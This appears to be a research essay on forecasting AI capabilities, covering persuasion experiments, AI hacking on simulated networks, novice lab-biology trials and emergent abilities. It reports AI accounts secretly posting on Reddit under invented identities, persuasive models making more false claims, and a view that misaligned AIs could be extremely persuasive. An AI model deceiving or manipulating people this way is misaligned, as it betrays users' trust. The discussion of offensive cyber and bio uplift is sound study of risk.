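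The reward model is the closest thing in these experiments to a game program's evaluation function. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest. This search, one move deep, made an open model with only 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

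That is impressive for a small model, but the method improved the leading models very little. The researchers suggest that those models' candidate replies may have been too similar for choosing among them to help much. Collecting the data also took a lot of people's time. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours, or four working years.

Giving people more information was an easier way to persuade them. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Methods that psychologists had developed for human persuaders, such as reframing an argument around the listener's moral values, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

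The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination of methods, which moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since one model told to make information up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because models trying to supply more facts included ones they were less likely to get right.

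The small benefit from tailoring is surprising, because people have long worried about AI that adapts its message to each voter. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for tailored messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage either, though it also found none for interaction. The best-known contrary result is in Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*. GPT-4 was level with human debaters when neither side knew anything about the opponent, but out-argued them 64% of the time when both had basic demographic information. That experiment had only a few hundred participants in each condition, so the much larger study is better evidence that tailoring usually adds little.

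### Against debaters and canvassers

These studies left open whether AI could out-persuade people who are good at persuading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 (*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, 2026). They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data. In 18,978 conversations, the persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people.

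The first three experiments used ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The AI partners were six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were instructed to concentrate on information.

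The researchers tried hard to find strong human opponents. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The researchers let the debaters vote on which policy positions to argue and paid them for about eight hours of research. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

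The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with participants who had chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Number | Movement in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
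| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The leads have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. They don't depend on a few weak opponents, since none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI. The best of them, a coached debater, moved opinion by 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI.

Debaters received eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's opinion, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their results was within the margin of error.

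In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity after the conversation. The latest version of the paper reports that AI increased donations by 14.7 percentage points of the bonus and was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The first version, from June, said nearly three times. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because in the June version the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from zero to 13 points. But the result matters because it measures what people did with real money, and earlier work had found that AI's effects on opinions and actions can be unrelated.

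### Speed in place of insight

The second experiment also tested an AI limited to roughly human length and speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of 1.7.

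So the AI beat experts because it could write more in the same conversation. Its tie with them at human speed is still remarkable, since they were among the world's best debaters and had just received eight hours of coaching. A slowed-down AI that matched them would have beaten the ordinary online workers by about five points.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text was persuasive mainly because of the information in it. Slowing the AI cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and of the strength of the arguments fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well the AI had understood them. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness.

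The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. An increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the coached debaters made only about five per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made twelve. They may have chosen better facts or used the rest of their words better. In the donation experiment, participants also rated the AI higher on emotional appeal and on getting them to plan a donation, although its instructions covered only information about what donations achieve.

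In short typed conversations about policy, the models could persuade people by quickly supplying many relevant facts from the enormous amount of text they had been trained on. They still could not simulate the listener, which was the obstacle that had made persuasion look difficult, and they gained little from knowing who the listener was. Similarly, Deep Blue could not judge positions well, but it looked far enough ahead that counting pieces was good enough. The comparison is loose because the models did not search through possible conversations, but in both cases studying how human experts do the task could have misled forecasters.

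This counts against forecasting from task structure alone. The experiments with expert persuaders began in October 2025, three months after AI reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad. AI therefore reached expert level at persuasion, where feedback is slow and noisy, at about the same time as at olympiad mathematics, where solutions can be checked reliably. Persuasive ability also seems to have arrived gradually. The two versions of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points in the 2025 study, and the models in the 2026 study moved it by about 13. The studies used different issues and comparison groups, so this is only a rough trend, but it shows no obvious jump.

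Altman's forecast looks right for conversations of this kind. The models that beat the debaters were far from superhuman at general work, as their record on long tasks shows. It is much less clear whether the forecast was right about persuasion more broadly.

### Few signs outside experiments

Linch (2026) is more cautious in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Linch defines persuasion to include mass persuasion, building relationships, capturing attention and deception, and places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional. Linch accepts the experimental results but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the world. A donation of less than a pound may also be poor evidence about larger decisions.

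Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations did no better. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five reached a substantial real audience, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

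Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments supply what is hardest to get, a person who has agreed to listen. Simon (2026) makes the same argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* and calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is useful, but much smaller than one would expect if talking to voters were the main expense.

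Some campaigns used the kind of AI that had worked in experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that exchange text messages with voters and can hold thousands of conversations a day. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied.

That figure supports the argument about attention but weakens the argument from election results. If a chatbot changed the vote of one in ten people who replied, which would be an extraordinary success, it would have shifted only 0.17% of the voters contacted, too few to detect with polls that were wrong by four points. The advertising figures are even weaker evidence, because an advertisement made with AI is not a conversation, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without theirs. The election shows that AI did not produce an enormous swing for the side that spent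 most on it, but it cannot show whether the chatbot conversations changed minds.

Effective persuasion can also go unnoticed. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Eagleman writes in *when the bots came to debate* that nobody on the forum noticed for four months. Linch reports that the accounts did better than about 98% of human users, whereas GPT-4o had beaten only about 78% in OpenAI's own test, in which paid raters judged written arguments. The accounts invented identities, including a trauma counsellor, which an approved experiment would not allow. Knowing a user's age, location and politics raised the success rate only from 17% to 18%.

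So the lack of visible cases is weak evidence that there are none. But the Reddit users had asked for arguments, so this episode does not show that AI can win the attention of people who have not asked for them.

Some voters now give chatbots that attention without being approached. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans were using chatbots for election information, and that the chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. The bottleneck Tadepalli and Simon describe applies mainly to campaigns that have to approach voters, and matters much less to a company whose chatbot people already consult. However, recommending a candidate when asked is different from trying to persuade.

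### Lasting influence

Nearly all these results measure opinion within minutes of a single conversation. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Linch describes a more durable effect from conversations with GPT-4, which reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%. The reduction was still there two months later.

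Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the 2026 experiments again in September, typically ten months after the conversation for the first two experiments and about five months after it for the others. The effects of both human and AI persuaders had shrunk substantially. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and the effect on their giving was no longer detectable. This follow-up was not part of the preregistered plan, but it is the best evidence so far that being more persuasive than an expert in one conversation does not produce much lasting influence.

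Repeated contact might have a larger effect, since nobody in these experiments talked to the same AI every day for a year, as many users now do. By October 2025, Altman had become more worried about AI persuading people accidentally than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a more extreme possibility, in which AI influences a person's friends and almost everything the person reads, so no single conversation has to succeed.

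The features that failed to delay short-term persuasion may matter more for lasting persuasion. A developer can train a reward model on changes of opinion that appear within ten minutes, but lasting influence takes months to measure, and by then the person has heard from many other people. Supplying more facts may not help if listeners forget them. Existing users could provide a huge number of long conversations to learn from, as *Persuasion Tools* anticipated, but a record of what someone typed does not show what changed their mind.

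## Hacking and laboratory biology, with fast and slow feedback

An attacker breaking into a computer system usually learns quickly whether an attempt has worked. A laboratory biology experiment can take days, depends on manual skill and often fails for unclear reasons. Both abilities are dangerous in the wrong hands, so comparing them is a good way to test whether task structure can predict when AI will acquire such capabilities.

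### What the structure predicts

| Feature | Hacking | Laboratory biology |
|---|---|---|
| Options at each step | Practically unlimited | Practically unlimited |
| Length | Minutes to weeks | Weeks to months |
| Judging success | Usually quick and clear | Slow, and a failure can have many causes |
| Hidden information | The target's weaknesses, which attempts can reveal | The state of the cells, which instruments reveal only in part |
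| Simulators and data | Exact copies of much software, easy to reset | No accurate simulator, and few published records of failures |

The number of options does not distinguish hacking from laboratory biology, but the other features favour hacking. If a laboratory attempt takes three days, one person can make at most 18 in a row in eight weeks. If an attempt on a program takes a minute, one computer can make about 80,000 in that time, and a developer can run thousands of copies. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast between mathematics, where checking takes almost no resources, and biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

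AI should therefore learn to hack early, and improve at it about as fast as it does at programming, where feedback is similar. It should help much less with laboratory work. Models can learn the answers to written biology questions from text, much as they learned to translate, so high scores on those questions should come early and be a poor guide to practical work. The features do not clearly predict whether progress will come in jumps. These predictions are also easy to make in 2026, when much of the record is already known, so a match with that record is weaker evidence than it looks.

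### Longer hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

AISI also measures a time horizon, as METR does for software, but mostly at 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The change raised the estimated yearly growth in the horizon from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. AISI applied a similar calculation to METR's software tasks and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, so hacking and programming improved at about the same pace.

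Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went well beyond the trend. AISI had estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or 23 months at the February rate. About seven months after Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. If that means a horizon of at least eight hours, the model was more than a year ahead of the trend. This calculation is rough, because six tasks are very few and another model may already have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5 in September. But it suggests a much larger jump than that of Opus 4.6, which may have beaten METR's trend by two or three months. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

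The horizon has the same weaknesses as METR's. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also limited how much text a model could process on each task, so the horizon understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

### Simulated networks

AISI's other measure is the cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to take over. This is a harder test because the model has to plan a long attack and keep track of what it has learned. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. A newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second range, *Cooling Tower*, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed *The Last Ones* in 3 of 10. If every step were equally likely to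 fail and no mistake could be repaired, a 60% success rate over 32 steps would require 98.4% reliability per step, and a 30% rate 96.3%.

AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to success. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12. Twelve straight successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that would be much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

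*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours. Given only a goal, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments on the network and combined the results. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. This work depends on quick feedback. A model can test dozens of wrong ideas in a night if the network responds to each attempt in seconds.

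Real attacks are harder. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI was responding to the attack. If defenders were responding, a failed attempt could reveal the attacker. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and the network was small and unlike those of most organisations. The results therefore show what models can do when feedback is fast and failed attempts have no penalty, which is somewhat easier than hacking in general.

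### More attacks, but few new ones

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on computer security and sees many of the attacks on them. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the NCSC's account in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers' tools worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned at once from failures and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

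This resembles brute-force search more than expert insight. Organisations had left many known weaknesses in place because nobody had time to look for them all, but an agent has enough time to do so.

The NCSC's statements that month are hard to reconcile. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, forecast an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, while officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency dated a rise in attacks to September. Both can be true if attackers were mostly using old vulnerabilities and had not yet turned to the new ones. Or the agency may have received more reports by then. Neither statement included a count of attacks, so the size of the rise is unknown.

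NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) came out in December, after the Zero Energy results. It followed a test of a leading commercial model, whereas the November statement of "no new capability" was about attackers' existing tools, which often ran on cheap open models. AISI estimates that the best open models trail the leading models at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in mid-November 2026, so if that gap holds, an open model would match it at hacking between March and June 2027.

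### Biology on paper

AI overtook experts on written biology tests early. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Answering these questions requires working out what went wrong in an experiment, which takes more than textbook facts.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give beginners this ability. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, with AI on some and only the internet on others. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds but little biology did longer computer-based tasks, either with AI or with only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio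 of odds, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI.

On the virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were adding little and sometimes making good answers worse.

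AI made no significant difference on one long task, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. Much of AI's advantage elsewhere may therefore have come from finding the right information.

### Novices in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether this help carries over to practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading models as well as the internet. The others had only the internet. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the production of a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions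 over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was completing the three core tasks. In a separate survey, biology experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) had predicted the results.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
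| Forecasters' prediction | 27% | 12% |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI produced no detectable benefit on the main measure, but nine completions are too few to say much about the size of the effect. The ratio between the groups' success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large benefit and considerable harm.

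Other measures looked better for AI. The AI group grew cells about six days sooner, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. A model pooling all the tasks estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is suggestive at most. A modest benefit seems likelier than none, but it would be far smaller than the benefit novices got on paper.

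### Knowledge, hands or time?

Even if AI gave the novices the knowledge they needed, a lack of hands-on skill seems to explain only part of their results. In support of that explanation, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video shows technique better than text does. But growing cells depends heavily on sterile technique and a trained eye, and far more novices managed it than the researchers had expected.

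Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that lack of knowledge was a bigger problem than it had seemed. In the task they examined, participants first had to choose materials and a method, which needs only reasoning and computation, and then do the practical work. In the AI group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested several options and later used a wrong one. Only 29 used the right materials with the right method, and 12 of the 60 completed the task.

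About half of the 60 people chose wrongly and failed before their manual skill could affect the result. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 41% succeeded. If perfect advice had led everyone to choose correctly, and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. More than half of the 29 still failed, so better advice would not have removed the practical difficulty.

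Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The knowledge part of the bottleneck is therefore shrinking, along with other reasoning errors. Slow feedback made the errors worse in 2025. A novice who chooses the wrong materials may not find out until the experiment fails, and may then blame their own technique.

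Participants could make unlimited attempts, but only within the eight weeks, and the AI group's faster progress might have led to more completions in a longer trial. But the heaviest AI users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

For experienced scientists, the difficulty is a different one, deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked for the next step. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what each laboratory actually decided. They interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it. The laboratories may not have made the best choices, and the benchmark comes from a company that works on this problem, but the result resembles the models' weak judgement of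 research proposals. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, similarly reports survey-based findings from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

### Forecasts that missed in opposite directions

The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. At their predicted rates, about nine people in the internet group and 21 in the AI group would have finished, but only five and four did. Chance could explain the shortfall in the internet group, but not the one in the AI group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw the results and one another's predictions.

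In hacking, even the best-informed people underestimated AI progress. AISI's November 2025 estimate of an eight-month doubling time was out of date within three months, and its revised estimate was too slow for the next leading models. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had also expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer". The Five Eyes intelligence alliance was more accurate. It warned in June 2026 that AI would transform hacking within months, and the rise that the NCSC later reported began in September. It is too early to judge the warning in NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

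Paying more attention to feedback would have improved both sets of forecasts. But there are only a handful of forecasts, and they concern different things. AISI tested what a model can do alone, while Active Site tested what a beginner can do with a model's advice. The gap on written tests between models and the novices using them suggests that some of the difference between the hacking and biology results comes from the novices. A model that controlled laboratory robots would avoid that problem, though it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

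### Other explanations for the order

Commercial demand is the most plausible alternative to fast feedback as an explanation. AI companies make a lot of money from programming, and hacking uses many of the same skills, so it may have improved as a by-product. The similar doubling times fit both explanations equally well, and fast feedback is part of what drew the companies to programming. But demand alone is not enough, because drug companies would pay enormous sums for an AI that made laboratory work succeed more often, and that demand has not produced one.

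Safeguards explain much less. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added protections to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Such protections could limit how much help the public gets from models with biology. But the models in Active Site's trial ran without the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and about 90% of the participants with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Companies could also have left biology out of training, but models that beat virologists on written questions evidently learned a lot of it.

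A more serious problem for the comparison is that the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, while the most impressive hacking results come from 2026. Sonnet 4.5, released a month after the trial ended, had a hacking horizon of only 16 minutes, so models were not yet very good at hacking either. A laboratory trial using models from late 2026 might well find a larger benefit.

That is hard to find out because slow feedback delays evaluators as well as learners. Active Site's participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory to produce nine completions. At the median time and cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy took about 185 hours and $2,000. The trial was published nearly eight months after its first session, and at AISI's February rate the hacking horizon more than triples in that time.

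## Sudden and gradual progress in language models

The tests behind the time horizons for hacking and software mark each attempt as a pass or a fail, so a model that almost succeeds scores no better than one that is far from succeeding. This can make steady improvement look sudden. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this effect to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the share that clear the hurdle goes from almost none to almost all over a small range of jump heights.

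### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. One example is a test of simple arithmetic, mainly adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA did the same at 68 billion. Extending the flat line from the smaller models would not have predicted these scores, and a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

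Emergent abilities appear suddenly as model size increases, but they can still arrive gradually over time if developers train models of every size in between.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had created most of the jumps. (This is Rylan Schaeffer, not the Jonathan Schaeffer who worked on checkers and Go.) Their argument starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so that probability is e^(−loss). Loss falls smoothly as models grow. But an exact-match test counts a ten-token answer as right only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of that is

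(e^(−loss))^10 = e^(−10 × loss)

Suppose the loss halves each time a model gets ten times larger:

| Relative size | Loss per token | Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
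| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

From the first model to the third, accuracy per token more than triples, but exact-match accuracy stays below 2%. Exact-match accuracy then rises to 61% by the sixth model, while accuracy per token rises by only 28 percentage points. Small tests make this rise look even more sudden. The second model gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so on a test of 100 questions it would almost certainly score zero, the same as a model with no ability.

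Multiple-choice tests also create a threshold, because the score depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 48% to 52% turns a wrong answer into a right one, although the squared error in that probability falls only from 0.27 to 0.23.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens needed correcting, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also created "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks, for example by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

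They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Both rules are very common, so that percentage would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench scores that use them. They claimed to have explained some of the reported cases, but not to have ruled out real emergence.

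Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged in their 2022 paper that exact-match scoring could disguise small, compounding gains as a jump, and on six tasks they found that loss improved while the scores stayed flat. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that smooth progress on some tasks doesn't show that progress is smooth on all of them. On a task involving transcribing the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself had a sharp bend, with no sign of it in smaller models. He also pointed out that nobody had yet used the smoother measures to predict a jump, as a forecaster would need to do.

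### When only complete success counts

All-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, as Wei wrote, and has little use for a close answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that can't do it at all.

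Some harms also have a threshold. An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network has not taken it over, and a novice who follows a nearly correct laboratory protocol may end up with nothing. In such cases the measure's threshold matches a real one, so the harm can become possible suddenly even if the model's loss has been falling smoothly. Other harms have no such threshold. An attacker who gets halfway may already have stolen valuable data, and a chatbot that becomes slightly more persuasive will change a few more minds.

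The threshold arrives earlier and more abruptly when retrying is easy. Suppose an attacker can run a model from the table 100 times and can tell when an attempt has worked. The second model then has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once, the third has an 84% chance, and the fourth almost always succeeds. The transition now takes little more than one tenfold increase in size, compared with three or four for a single attempt. An evaluator might consider the third model harmless after seeing it fail 98% of single attempts.

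In principle, forecasters could use a smoother measure to predict when the all-or-nothing score will rise sharply, but they would have to break the task into parts in advance. CSET cites an experiment at the research organisation RAND in which teams spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with help from a language model and some without. Addition can be scored digit by digit, but no obvious continuous score would have shown how large a model must be before it helps with a plan like that. Windows on Theory makes a similar point about reasoning in general, that people may not know how to divide a complex task into predictable parts until they have solved it. Schaeffer and colleagues had an easier problem because they chose their smoother measures after others had found the jumps.

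### A new method, more compute or a missing part

Step-by-step reasoning is the best-known case of a new method breaking a trend. According to Bengio and colleagues, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as they grew. The sum 57,384,961 + 42,615,039 = 100,000,000 shows why this helps. The first digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts with the last digits of the two numbers. A model that answers immediately has to work out every carry before it writes anything, while one that writes out its working from right to left only has to add two digits and a carry at each step.

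Writing out intermediate steps helped only sufficiently large models. Wei and colleagues report that training models to do this for eight-digit addition helped only those with at least 40 million parameters. On mathematical word problems, prompting for intermediate steps beat asking for a direct answer only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models made errors in the intermediate steps and did worse. Step-by-step prompting would have worked on large models before anyone tried it, so a model's abilities can also jump after its release, without further training.

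Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, treat reasoning as a separate component of progress, fitting METR's time horizons with one S-shaped curve for the basic model and another for reasoning. In February 2026 they forecast that progress would soon level off unless another breakthrough of similar size arrived. That forecast now looks wrong, since METR's November update put the doubling time at 3.6 months. Their framing is still useful, because a smooth trend may combine gains from several methods that each level off. Extending such a trend means assuming that new methods will keep arriving in time to sustain it.

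More compute can also be enough without a new method. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When given one example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, with roughly ten times the training compute of its 62-billion-parameter version. Because the test gives no partial credit, the probabilities PaLM gave to correct answers may have improved before its score did. But even if ability rises smoothly with compute, a company that suddenly uses ten times as much training compute can produce a real jump in ability in a short time. If compute normally triples each year, that one step delivers about two years of progress.

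The third kind of break happens when a skill needs several parts and a model has all but one. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in small language models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They trained models of five sizes, starting from ten different sets of random numbers at each size. In one task, the model sees a sequence of numbers, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it.

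The model does this with two attention heads, which are parts of the network that control which earlier tokens it draws on. One head links each number to the number before it. The other uses those links to find where the current number appeared earlier and copies what came next, so neither head is much use here without the other.

The probability that a model gave to the correct number stayed very low for much of its training, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the version from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, while inserting a single head's pattern recovered much less.

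The timing also depended heavily on luck. Larger models learned the skill earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different points, and some of the smallest never did. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split in models trained to add numbers. At many sizes, some runs could add longer numbers than they had trained on and others mostly could not. So someone who trains one model at each size may see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on which runs they get. Averaging over many runs would show how the odds of success change with size, but nobody trains a leading model dozens of times.

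### Crashing waves and rising tides

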